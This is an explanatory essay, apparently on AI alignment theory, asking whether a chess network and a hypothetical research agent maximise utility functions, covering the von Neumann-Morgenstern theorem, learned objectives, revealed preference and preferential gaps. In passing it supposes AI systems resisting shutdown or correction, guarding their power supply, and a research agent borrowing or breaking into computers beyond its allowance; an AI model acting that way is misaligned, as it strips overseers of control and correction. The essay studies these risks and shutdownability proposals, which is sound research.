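# Does an AI with a narrow objective maximise a utility function, and what does it want?

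## The question, and a chess program as the running example

A chess program takes a position as input and returns a move. Strong programs have outplayed the best humans for decades, and from a winning position they nearly always win, whatever defence the opponent chooses. We naturally describe such a program as trying to win.

That description predicts very little away from the board. The program does not look for weaker opponents, start extra games or try to get more computing power, although all of these would bring more wins. The online essay *Chess bots do not have goals* adds that the program does not bait weaker players into mistakes. When an opponent makes an illegal move, the program does not claim a win or reply with an illegal move of its own.

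We can ask whether a system like this maximises a utility function, which means, roughly, whether there is a way to assign numbers to outcomes so that its choices score highest. We can also ask what it wants, if anything. It might want to win, to win only by legal moves, or just to output a good move whenever it receives a position.

The questions matter to AI safety researchers because a capable system that maximised almost any utility function over the state of the world would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. If training produced such a system with a utility function that differed from what people intended, the system would resist attempts to correct it. A sufficiently capable system could succeed, with catastrophic results.

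In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the example for this argument is a chess machine: a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Existing chess programs do none of what the argument predicts for the robot, and people disagree about why. According to *Chess bots do not have goals*, many utility functions look like "trying to win" over valid chess moves, but only a few of them still look like it in the wider world, and nothing in training favours those few. A staff member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, replied under the essay that chess systems are safe because they can take so few actions, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". Both agree on what the program does. Their dispute is partly about wording, since *Chess bots do not have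 goals* counts a system as goal-oriented only if a simple goal still predicts its behaviour outside the game, and partly about what more general systems will do.

### Policies, outcomes and expected utility

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess program simple enough to serve as the running example, a neural network with 270 million parameters. It receives a text description of the current position and one legal move, and it returns an estimate of the chance of winning after that move. The program repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. It has no memory of earlier moves and cannot receive information about other opponents or spare computers.

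A system's *task domain* is the set of situations and actions its makers built or trained it for. For the chess program, these are chess positions and legal moves. *Off-task behaviour* is anything a system does outside its task domain. The chess program can do almost nothing there, so its not seeking extra games is weak evidence about what it would do with wider abilities.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation a system could face. The chess network's policy usually gives a single move probability 1. For online play, Ruoss and colleagues randomised the network's choices during the first five full moves, strongly favouring high-scoring moves, so that opponents could not beat it by replaying an old game.

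An *outcome* is a result that can matter for its own sake, such as a win, a draw or a loss. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome. To get the *expected utility* of an action, multiply each outcome's utility by the probability that the action leads to it, and add the results:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

Suppose a win has utility 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. A player can force a draw, or can sacrifice a knight for a 60% chance of a win and a 40% chance of a loss. The draw has expected utility 0.5 and the sacrifice has 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so a player who maximises expected utility sacrifices the knight. If a draw were worth 0.7, the same player would take the draw. Both utility functions rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but they lead to different moves, so the player's choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

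The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a way to find those gaps, which the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926. The player chooses between a certain draw and a lottery between a win and a loss, and we vary the odds until the player values the two options equally. If this happens at a 3/4 chance of a win, and a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the draw is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. With a loss at 1 and a win at 5, the draw would be worth 4, and the player would make the same choices.

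### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem guarantees

This procedure takes for granted that the player judges lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when that assumption is justified. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries, and it rests on four conditions:

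- **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or values them exactly equally.
- **Transitivity.** If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If B is at least as good as A, this stays true when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

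Preferences can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function if and only if they meet all four conditions. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

The conditions rule out some preferences that people actually have. The economist Maurice Allais described one such pattern in the 1950s. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34% chance of $2,400 as well. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits both choices, yet many people who make them see nothing irrational in doing so. Completeness also has critics. One objection, given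 in the Stanford Encyclopedia, is that an agent may not have to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

To apply the theorem to a chess program, we have to decide what counts as its preferences. Many economists treat preference as just a pattern of choice. On that view the program's preferences are automatically complete, because it always plays some move. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view it is an open question whether a chess program has any preferences, and so whether the theorem applies to it.

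Fitting a utility function is also different from having one. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) defines maximising expected utility as a strategy of assigning values to outcomes and probabilities to the results of each action, then picking the action with the best average. An agent can satisfy the theorem without following this strategy, since the theorem concerns only the pattern of its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports the same objection from several philosophers, who add that an agent whose preferences fit the expected-utility description also fits rival descriptions, on which it has different degrees of belief and does not maximise expected utility. The preferences alone therefore cannot settle which description is true.

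### Training objective, descriptive utility function and internal goal

When someone says a chess program's objective is to win, they may mean any of three things. The *training objective* is the score that training used to adjust the system. The *descriptive utility function* is the one that best summarises what the finished system does. An *internal goal* is something the system represents internally and uses to select its actions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls these the base objective, the behavioral objective and the mesa-objective.

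Hubinger and colleagues' simplest illustration is a bottle cap. It keeps water in the bottle, and a designer chose its shape for that purpose, but nothing inside the cap compares options. You can still write a utility function for it that gives 1 to whatever the cap does and 0 to everything else, but that function is useless for predicting what the cap will do. In their definition, a system has a mesa-objective only if it searches through possible outputs or plans and scores them by an explicit internal criterion. Behaviour alone cannot establish that a system works this way.

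A training objective can also leave the internal goal undetermined. Hubinger and colleagues imagine rewarding an agent for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things would score equally well throughout training. Painting the doors blue would reveal the difference, because only the first agent would still head for them.

The three already differ in real chess programs. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to predict the win percentage that Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, had calculated for about 15 billion pairs of position and move. The network was never rewarded for winning a game, but it plays at grandmaster level against humans in fast online games, so "it plays to win" describes its behaviour well, though imperfectly. The training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it took three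 moves or thirty. When the network was far ahead, several moves therefore tied for best, and it sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

Researchers can study the internals of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves, and a separate search procedure tests them by playing out continuations. The move-proposing part of the network is trained to match how often the search visited each move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) showed that the network represents future moves internally even without the search. A simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy from the network's internal activity on a set of puzzles. Cruz (2025), in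 *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and takes several lines of play into account.

This look-ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the move that each layer of the network favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked a different move first. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced them with a quiet move. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. The training objective was not at fault either, because the training search put an average of 93% of its weight on the winning move when run on the same puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's internal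 activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network found the winning move in 72% of the puzzles it had missed.

In those positions, the training objective and the look-ahead both favour the winning move, but the finished network plays a safer one. A utility function fitted to its moves would have to include a preference for safer moves that no one put into the training objective. This finding is limited because the causal tests cover one network, the puzzles are unusual positions that reward sacrifices, and the full program recovers the winning moves if it has enough time to search. Look-ahead also doesn't establish that the network has a goal, since it can represent future moves without representing winning as their purpose.

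### A research agent

Chess leaves out a feature that matters for more general systems, so this report also uses a second example, an AI research agent that can write code, run experiments and send messages. A laboratory gives the agent a project and ten computers, and tells it to finish the project using those ten.

The chess program never faces the choice of whether to cheat, because it scores only legal moves. In the notation that Ruoss and colleagues used, there are only 1,968 possible moves. The MIRI staff member argued that with so few outputs, people can list every one in advance and check that none is dangerous. No such list exists for the research agent. It could ask for an eleventh computer, borrow one without asking, or break into one, and only the instruction marks these as the wrong way to finish. *Chess bots do not have goals* questions whether the number of outputs is what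 matters and points instead to the narrowness of training. On that view, a language model trained hard at chess would become good at it without coming to want to win.

Suppose the laboratory trained the agent by rewarding finished projects, and the agent has so far finished every project on the ten computers it had. Its record fits "finish the project" and "finish the project on these ten computers" equally well, and either could be its internal goal, if it has one. The two goals would lead to different behaviour if a project needed more than ten computers.

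## Why every policy maximises some utility function

The research agent's record fits two goals equally well, and it could fit others too. For any policy, even one that loses at chess on purpose or presses keys at random, we can write down a utility function that the policy maximises. We can do this without knowing what the system is for, as long as we know its policy and can freely choose what the function assigns numbers to.

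The *domain of the utility function* is the set of things it assigns numbers to. These might be end results such as wins and draws, single actions, or whole histories, meaning the full sequences of situations a system meets and actions it takes. This domain is separate from the task domain.

### Scoring whole histories

Take a policy that always picks the same action in the same situation, as the chess network does outside its randomised openings. We can build a utility function over histories like this:

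1. Go through a history one action at a time.
2. At each step, look up what the policy would have done there.
3. If every action matches, give the history a 1. If even one differs, give it a 0.

In symbols:

U(h) = 1 if aₜ = π(hₜ) at every step t, and 0 otherwise

Here π is the policy, aₜ is the action at step t, and hₜ is everything that happened before that action. Whatever the opponent or chance does, following π produces only histories in which every action matches π, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a utility above 1, so no policy can do better. A policy that departs from π at some point with probability p has an expected utility of 1 − p.

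For the chess network, this function assigns 1 to every game in which all the network's moves are the ones its policy selects, including games it loses, and 0 to any game with a different move, even a win. We can build a function in the same way for a program designed to lose, and that program maximises its function too.

The third step scores the history as a whole, on whether every action matches the network's choice, so that a policy gains nothing by prolonging the game. If each matching action earned a point, a network one move from checkmate would earn only one point by playing it, because the game would end. Another policy could give away its queen instead, lose that point, and then earn forty by matching the network's choices for the rest of the longer game.

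AI Impacts points out that any observed history is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others, so we can construct such a function without knowing the policy. This works even for a system that acts at random, but only in hindsight. Before the system acted, a policy that aimed for that particular history would have had a higher expected utility than one that reached it by luck. Showing that a random policy maximises expected utility therefore requires a different construction.

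### Scoring single actions

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves in an appendix that any policy is optimal under some reward function. The paper is mainly about when improving a system's score on an imperfect measure can lower its score on the true measure.

The setting is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The system is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. Each step brings a numerical *reward*, which is *Markov* if it depends only on the current step. The utility of a history is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less, and an optimal policy maximises the expected sum.

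For a policy π, Skalse and colleagues define the reward like this:

R(s, a, s′) = 0 if π ever takes action a in state s, and −1 otherwise

Following π never costs a point. No reward is above 0, so no policy can beat it, and the proof is complete.

Suppose that in some position a policy plays a knight move half the time and a pawn move half the time, and never moves its queen. The knight and pawn moves earn 0 and the queen move earns −1. The policy gets the best possible score, but so does a policy that always moves the knight, or one that moves the knight nine times in ten and the pawn otherwise. The reward function shows which actions the policy avoids, but not how often it takes each of the others. If the policy never randomises, every action but one earns −1 in each state, so the policy is the only optimal one, apart from policies that differ from it only in states that never come up.

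A fully random policy gives every action some chance, so the construction assigns every action a reward of 0. The random policy maximises this constant function, and so does every other policy. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function *trivial* when it gives all policies the same value. The chess network's opening moves come close to this case. If its randomisation gives every legal opening move some chance, however small, the construction assigns them all a reward of 0, and always playing the worst one would also be optimal under that reward function.

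No reward function can make a random policy the only optimal one, though a random policy can tie with others. The expected score of a random choice is the average of the scores of the actions it mixes, so it can equal the highest score only if all of those actions have that score. If a fully random policy is optimal, then all actions are equally good in every state that can arise, and all policies tie. This fits a standard result, cited in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that does not randomise.

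A utility function can favour the random policy over any policy that never flips coins if we enlarge its domain so that an outcome includes how the action was chosen. For example, the function could give a point for each action chosen by a coin flip.

### Shah's conclusion and the twitching robot

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah concluded that the claim "it maximises some utility function" does not, by itself, exclude any behaviour. If the claim is true of every policy, we can't use it to predict what a particular system will do, such as whether the research agent will ask for an eleventh computer or steal one.

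Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* describes a utility function for it, like the bottle cap's, that assigns 1 to whatever follows from its actual twitches and 0 to anything else. The robot maximises this function, but few people would say it is trying to achieve anything.

This robot looks the same as one that maximises the number of times it twitches, as long as the motor works and nobody interferes. Shah agrees that the twitch-maximising robot would be dangerous. It would have reason to guard its motors and power supply, and to stop anyone who came to switch it off. The robot that merely twitches does none of this. If its motor burns out, it stops moving, and its utility function assigns a 1 to that history. Both robots maximise a utility function, and whether a robot is dangerous depends on which function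 it maximises.

This is consistent with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Its conditions restrict how an agent's choices fit together, and observed choices can violate them only if the same outcome appears more than once. For example, someone who chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea violates transitivity, and we can see this because each drink appears in two of the choices. If an outcome is an entire history of the world, only one outcome ever happens, so the agent's observed behaviour could never violate the conditions, although they would still restrict what it said about hypothetical histories.

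Another researcher, Richard Ngo, made a similar point in a comment on Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Ngo wrote that if we infer utility from behaviour, the description "utility maximiser" "applies to any agent", so it can't be what people mean when they worry about goal-directed AI. Grace had argued that coherence also depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. Ngo agreed that internal features matter but found no satisfactory account of them in the essay. The closest it came to defining preference was as a tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, which still defines preference by behaviour.

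Ngo compared utility to health points, which measure how much more damage a video-game character can take before dying. He argued that we could prove theorems about health points in a game, but that trying to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible wouldn't help an engineer understand livers. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that health points would be a great advance in medicine if similar injuries reduced everyone's health points by about the same number. Ngo accepted that such a number could help doctors decide whom to treat first.

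Kokotajlo's "if" is important here. A number fitted in one case is useful when it carries over to the next. A utility function that scores only whether an action matches the policy never gives us such a number, because we have to consult the policy in each case to compute the score.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

The claim that every policy maximises some utility function gains some content if we restrict what the function can assign numbers to. Many researchers accept the *reward hypothesis*, which says that all goals and purposes amount to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this hypothesis for Markov rewards in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In their set-up, a designer decides which policies are acceptable, then looks for a reward function under which exactly those policies are optimal. They proved that for some tasks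 no such reward function exists.

A small case is enough to show why. A system passes through a left room and then a right room, and takes action A or action B in each. Its task is to take the same action in both. (Abel and colleagues work through the mirror image, in which the system has to use each action once.) Write L for rewards in the left room and R for rewards in the right. The four policies score as follows:

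| Policy | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | Yes | L(A) + R(A) |
| B, then B | Yes | L(B) + R(B) |
| A, then B | No | L(A) + R(B) |
| B, then A | No | L(B) + R(A) |

The two acceptable totals add up to L(A) + L(B) + R(A) + R(B), and so do the two unacceptable ones. Suppose both acceptable policies reach the highest possible total, M. Their totals add up to 2M, so the unacceptable totals must also add up to 2M. Neither of those can exceed M, so each must equal M. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore also makes the unacceptable ones optimal. This is still true if reward in the second room counts for less, and Abel and colleagues found that changing how actions lead from state to state does not avoid the problem either.

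This is compatible with the construction that makes any single policy optimal. To single out "A, then A", we subtract a point for choosing B in either room. But no Markov reward can score both "A, then A" and "B, then B" above the two mismatches. If a machine sometimes does one and sometimes the other, but never mixes them, the claim "it maximises a Markov reward, and everything it avoids scores lower" is false. This claim can turn out to be wrong, unlike the bare claim that a machine maximises a Markov reward.

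We can remove the obstacle by assigning numbers to whole histories, with a 1 for the two matching histories and a 0 for the others. We can also remove it by redrawing the states, so that entering the right room after A and entering it after B count as different states. Abel and colleagues take the states as given, so their result depends on how the world is divided into states.

Other tasks, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, fail in the same way. Abel and colleagues ran an experiment with small environments, usually with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether each set had a reward function that singled it out. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such function. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

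Some tasks that fail the standard of exact optimality meet a looser one, which only requires every acceptable policy to earn more reward than every unacceptable one. Suppose that every policy except "B, then B" is acceptable. The three acceptable policies can't tie for first place unless the fourth ties with them. But a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B gives them totals of 2, 1 and 1, against 0 for "B, then B", so they meet the looser standard. The matching task fails even this standard, because its two acceptable policies have the same combined reward as its two unacceptable ones, so they can't both earn more than the other two.

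### What counts as the same outcome

We could instead assign utilities to momentary states of the world. Ngo's essay *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) uses the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If only the current city and the money matter, and the traveller could have stayed put, no utility function fits, because the traveller ends up back in San Francisco with $150 less. If we assign utilities to whole journeys, a function can fit, because the traveller might value round trips.

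Assigning utilities to states of the world excludes some behaviour, but it also excludes goals that seem sensible. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one time doesn't determine whether this has happened, because records can disappear and people can forge them.

The traveller also never returns to quite the same state, because they come back a little older, with new memories and perhaps sunburnt. If these differences count, no state ever repeats, and a utility function over states can fit any journey as easily as one over histories. Restricting utility functions to states therefore rules out behaviour only once we decide that a sunburn doesn't make San Francisco a different outcome. Ngo later doubted that the essay's two definitions of coherence, one for states and one for histories,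 were useful, but stood by its general argument.

The same issue comes up in chess. A player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, so two identical boards can have different values depending on what came before. The chess network has no memory of earlier moves, so it cannot treat the two boards differently.

### Testing a random shopper

Economists have long given content to the claim that someone maximises a utility function by assigning utilities only to baskets of goods. They then check whether a shopper's purchases contradict each other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this method, called *revealed preference*, to a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson.

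Suppose a shopper buys x kilos of apples and y kilos of pears. On Monday, apples cost $1 a kilo and pears cost $2, and the shopper spends $6, so x + 2y = 6. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, so 2x + y = 6. The utility function may depend on what is in the basket but not on the day. We also assume that more fruit is better. Otherwise, a constant function would fit any purchases, just as it fits any policy.

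Say the shopper buys 1 kilo of apples and 2.5 kilos of pears on Monday, then 2.5 kilos of apples and 1 kilo of pears on Tuesday. Tuesday's basket would have cost $4.50 on Monday, with $1.50 left for more fruit, so Monday's purchase implies that the shopper prefers Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would also have cost $4.50 on Tuesday, with $1.50 left over, so Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite. No utility function over baskets can rank each above the other.

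Suppose instead that the shopper chooses at random, with every point on each budget line equally likely. Monday's basket would have left money over on Tuesday if 2x + y < 6. On Monday's line, y = (6 − x)/2, so this means 1.5x + 3 < 6, or x < 2. Since x can be anything from 0 to 6, the probability is 1/3. By symmetry, the probability that Tuesday's basket would have left money over on Monday is also 1/3. A contradiction requires both, which has probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the random shopper's choices are consistent with maximising a utility function eight times out of nine.

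With more purchases, contradictions can also run through chains, where one basket beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. The *Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) rules out all such contradictions. If the shopper's choices show basket P to be at least as good as basket Q, directly or through a chain, then the shopper must never choose Q when P would have cost less. By a theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967, a finite set of purchases fits some utility function on which more is better if and only if it satisfies GARP. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains why the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

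A test that catches one random shopper in nine is weak, but it gets stronger quickly. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed judging such tests by how often they catch people who choose at random. We can extend the fruit example to see how the rate rises. If the shopper faces each of the two budgets n times, a contradiction appears once at least one Monday basket and at least one Tuesday basket fall in the risky third of their lines. The probability of that is (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)²:

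| Times the shopper faces each budget | Chance of a contradiction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 97% |

People also fail the test over a long series of choices. *GARP-EFM* (2026) applied it to an experiment in which 154 people each made choices from 50 budgets, and only 20 of them satisfied GARP. The rest were presumably not choosing at random, so a strict pass or fail is too crude for long records. Economists often use an efficiency index instead, which measures how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradictions. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1, and the shopper who twice passed over a $4.50 basket with $6 to spend scores 4.50/6 = 0.75.

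Chen and colleagues gave tests of this kind to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, in 2023. Andrews reports that its average index was above 0.997 for choices about risk, time, sharing with others and food, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But the tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets. Later work that Andrews cites found that language models become substantially less consistent when the prompt assigns them a role such as "economist". This makes it unclear whether the model or each role has to be consistent, and Andrews suggests testing each role separately. Even a perfect score wouldn't identify the model's objective, because many utility functions fit the same finite set of choices.

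Adding goods makes random choices more likely to pass, whereas adding budgets makes them less likely to. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which random choices pass 82% of the time with two goods and about 95% with three. They prove that for a fixed number of choices, and under mild conditions on prices, the pass rate approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows.

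In the fruit example, Monday's basket is risky only if the shopper spends more than two thirds of the money on pears, the cheaper fruit on Tuesday. With two goods, a random shopper often does this. With a thousand goods, a random shopper spreads the money thinly and almost never spends that large a share on the ones that are cheaper on another day. An AI system that can do many things is probably more like the shopper with a thousand goods, so a short record of its choices could fit some utility function almost automatically, even in a domain where a long record would not.

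### Fixing the domain

Whether the chess network maximises a utility function depends on what the function assigns numbers to. If it assigns them to whole games or single moves, the network does maximise one, and would even if it played terribly. If it assigns them to wins, draws and losses, the answer depends on how well the network plays and on which probabilities we use. Outside its randomised openings, the network maximises its chance of winning by its own estimates, but not always by the true chances, since it has failed to win some games from winning positions. If the function assigns numbers to states of the whole world, we can infer very little from the network's moves, because it never chooses between, say, winning a game and gaining a spare computer.

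We can't say whether an AI maximises a utility function until we specify what the function assigns numbers to and which differences between outcomes count. If the research agent's utility function is defined only over finished and unfinished projects, it can't depend on whether the agent borrowed an eleventh computer along the way. A function defined over whole histories can, but then some such function will fit whatever the agent does.

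## What random behaviour outside the task shows

The chess network has no actions away from the board, so suppose it can press one of three buttons before each game. Its training never involved the buttons, and it presses one at random, each with probability 1/3. The first button changes the colour of the squares and the second turns on a lamp. Neither affects the game, which the network then wins with probability 0.6. The third button swaps the opponent for a weaker one and raises the probability of winning to 0.9.

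### What the buttons rule out

As with the random policies in the previous section, a random choice maximises expected utility only if every option it might pick is tied for best. Pressing one of the three buttons at random gives the network a (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.9)/3 = 0.7 chance of winning, while always pressing the third would give it 0.9. So the network does not maximise its chance of winning, however well it plays once the game starts.

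Pressing at random also falls short if the network's goal is the narrower one of winning by legal moves. Choosing a weaker opponent breaks no rule about how the pieces move, so wins against one still count, and the buttons are still worth 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9. If the third button instead secretly added a queen to the network's side, wins after pressing it would not count. The values would then be 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and a network with this goal would avoid that button. It would press at random only among buttons that made no difference to its legal wins.

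A utility function that fits the random presses must either leave out the third button's effect on the following game or cancel it. One such function scores each move by how good it is in its position and gives nothing for the final result, so an easier game brings no extra utility. Another counts a win over the weaker opponent as two thirds of an ordinary win, which makes the third button worth 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. Both reward good play but give no credit for an easier opponent, so they count only some of the ways to cause a win.

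Some AI safety researchers have proposed cancelling effects in this way on purpose. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes one such proposal, *utility indifference*, which adds a correcting term to an agent's utility function so that shutting down always has the same expected utility as carrying on.

All of this assumes the network can tell what the buttons do. A network that wanted to win but expected the same result from all three would also have no reason to favour any of them, so it could press at random and still be maximising by its own estimates. Before drawing conclusions from the random presses, we would have to let the network learn their consequences.

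If the AI still pressed at random, there would be three main explanations. *Indifference* means it values the options exactly equally, so any small bonus to one would decide the choice. *Preference plus noise* means it values one option more but chooses unreliably. A *preferential gap* means it prefers neither option, yet a small bonus to one would not decide the choice.

### Preference plus noise

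The usual model of noisy choice is the *softmax* rule, also called the Boltzmann rule. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × utility):

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

The sum runs over all the available options. The number β measures how reliably utility guides the choice. If we use the winning chances as utilities, the rule gives these probabilities for the three buttons:

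| β | First button | Second button | Third button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 15% | 15% | 69% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 91% |

Every option is equally likely if β is 0, because every exponent is then 0, or if the utility function is constant, because the exponents are then all equal. A network whose utility function strongly favours winning but whose β is 0 therefore behaves exactly like one with a constant utility function, and we can't tell them apart however many button presses we observe.

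The rule depends only on β multiplied by the differences in utility, so doubling β and halving the utilities does not change the network's behaviour. Small values of β are also hard to detect. With β = 0.1, the network would press the third button 34.0% of the time instead of 33.3%, and we would need about 20,000 presses to notice the difference.

We can compare this with the network's play on the board. Suppose that when one of two moves has a winning chance 0.3 higher than the other, the network plays the better one 99% of the time. Then β is about 15. With the same β, it would press the third button 98% of the time. Someone who explains the random presses by noise must therefore claim that β falls from 15 to about 0 when the network goes from the board to the buttons. This could be true of a network that has had no practice with buttons, but this additional claim needs its own evidence.

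Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) report in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that softmax describes human behaviour better than perfect rationality on various data sets. Softmax fails where people repeatedly make the same mistake. If a chess player falls for the same trap in every game, then under softmax the repeated error counts as evidence that the player likes the losing move.

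### Separating preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether we could infer both an agent's preferences and its errors from its behaviour, without assuming a fixed model of the errors. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The task is to start from a policy and find the planner and the reward function that produced it.

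Any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. More data cannot identify the reward function, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly. The proof covers policies that don't randomise, but the same setting can imitate random ones.

For the chess network with its three buttons, at least four accounts fit equally well:

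| What the network values | How it turns this into choices |
|---|---|
| Winning | Skilfully on the board, at random off it |
| Good moves, whatever the result | Skilfully everywhere, with ties among the buttons |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| Losing | By picking the worst way to lose on the board, at random off it |

We would normally reject the last two because they seem contrived. When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that works here. They measured an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

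Any complete account of a planner and a reward function lets us calculate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The account on which the network values nothing is about as simple as any account can be, because it consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. The account on which the network wants to lose is barely longer than the one on which it wants to win, because it only adds two minus signs to reverse the goal and the planner. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether the network wants to win or to lose.

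Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account of a human is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to include such details. They present this argument as a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments. Their proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since an artificial one could make any chosen account short.

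The mistake could be harmful when an AI tries to serve someone by inferring what they want. If the AI assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

They suggest adding *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that we cannot learn from observation. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

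*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives a later, partial answer along these lines. It assumes that an agent chooses one course of events over another more than half the time if and only if it prefers the first. An observer can then recover the agent's preferences from random choices without knowing anything else about how the randomness arises. The assumption excludes the network that wants to lose, because that network nearly always picks what it likes least. It also implies that an agent has no preference when its choices are exactly even, so it settles the case of the buttons by excluding in advance a network that prefers the third button but chooses with β = 0.

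### Preferential gaps and the small-bonus test

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, define an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and as lacking a preference if it would choose between them at random. Someone who picks X 70% of the time has no preference on this definition, but prefers X according to *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. Cullen and colleagues argue that if this person did prefer X, they would be deliberately choosing the worse option 30% of the time, which seems irrational. Those who treat the randomness as noise can reply that people sometimes choose the worse option by mistake.

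Their definition doesn't distinguish indifference from preferential gaps, since both lead to random choice. We can tell them apart by adding a small bonus to one option. Suppose the research agent must choose between two projects and scores each for speed and accuracy. It prefers one project to the other only if that project scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one.

- Project A scores 2 for speed and 5 for accuracy.
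- Project B scores 5 for speed and 2 for accuracy.
- Project A+ is project A with a bonus of 0.1 on each score, so it has 2.1 and 5.1.

The agent prefers A+ to A. It has no preference between A and B, and still has none between A+ and B, because B is faster and A+ is more accurate. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, it would value them equally, so it would have to prefer A+ to B. This gap in its preferences lasts only until the bonus reaches 3. At that point the improved project is as fast as B and much more accurate, so the agent prefers it.

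These preferences violate completeness, one of the four conditions of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and no utility function over the projects represents them. Such a function would have to give A, B and A+ all the same value, while also giving A+ a higher value than A. A constant function would permit all these choices as ties, but it would make the agent's reliable choice of A+ over A a coincidence.

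The next table shows what each reading predicts. For the noisy agents, A and B have equal utility and the bonus is worth 0.1.

| Reading | A against B | A+ against A | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Random | Always A+ | Always A+ |
| Noise with β = 10 | 50% A | 73% A+ | 73% A+ |
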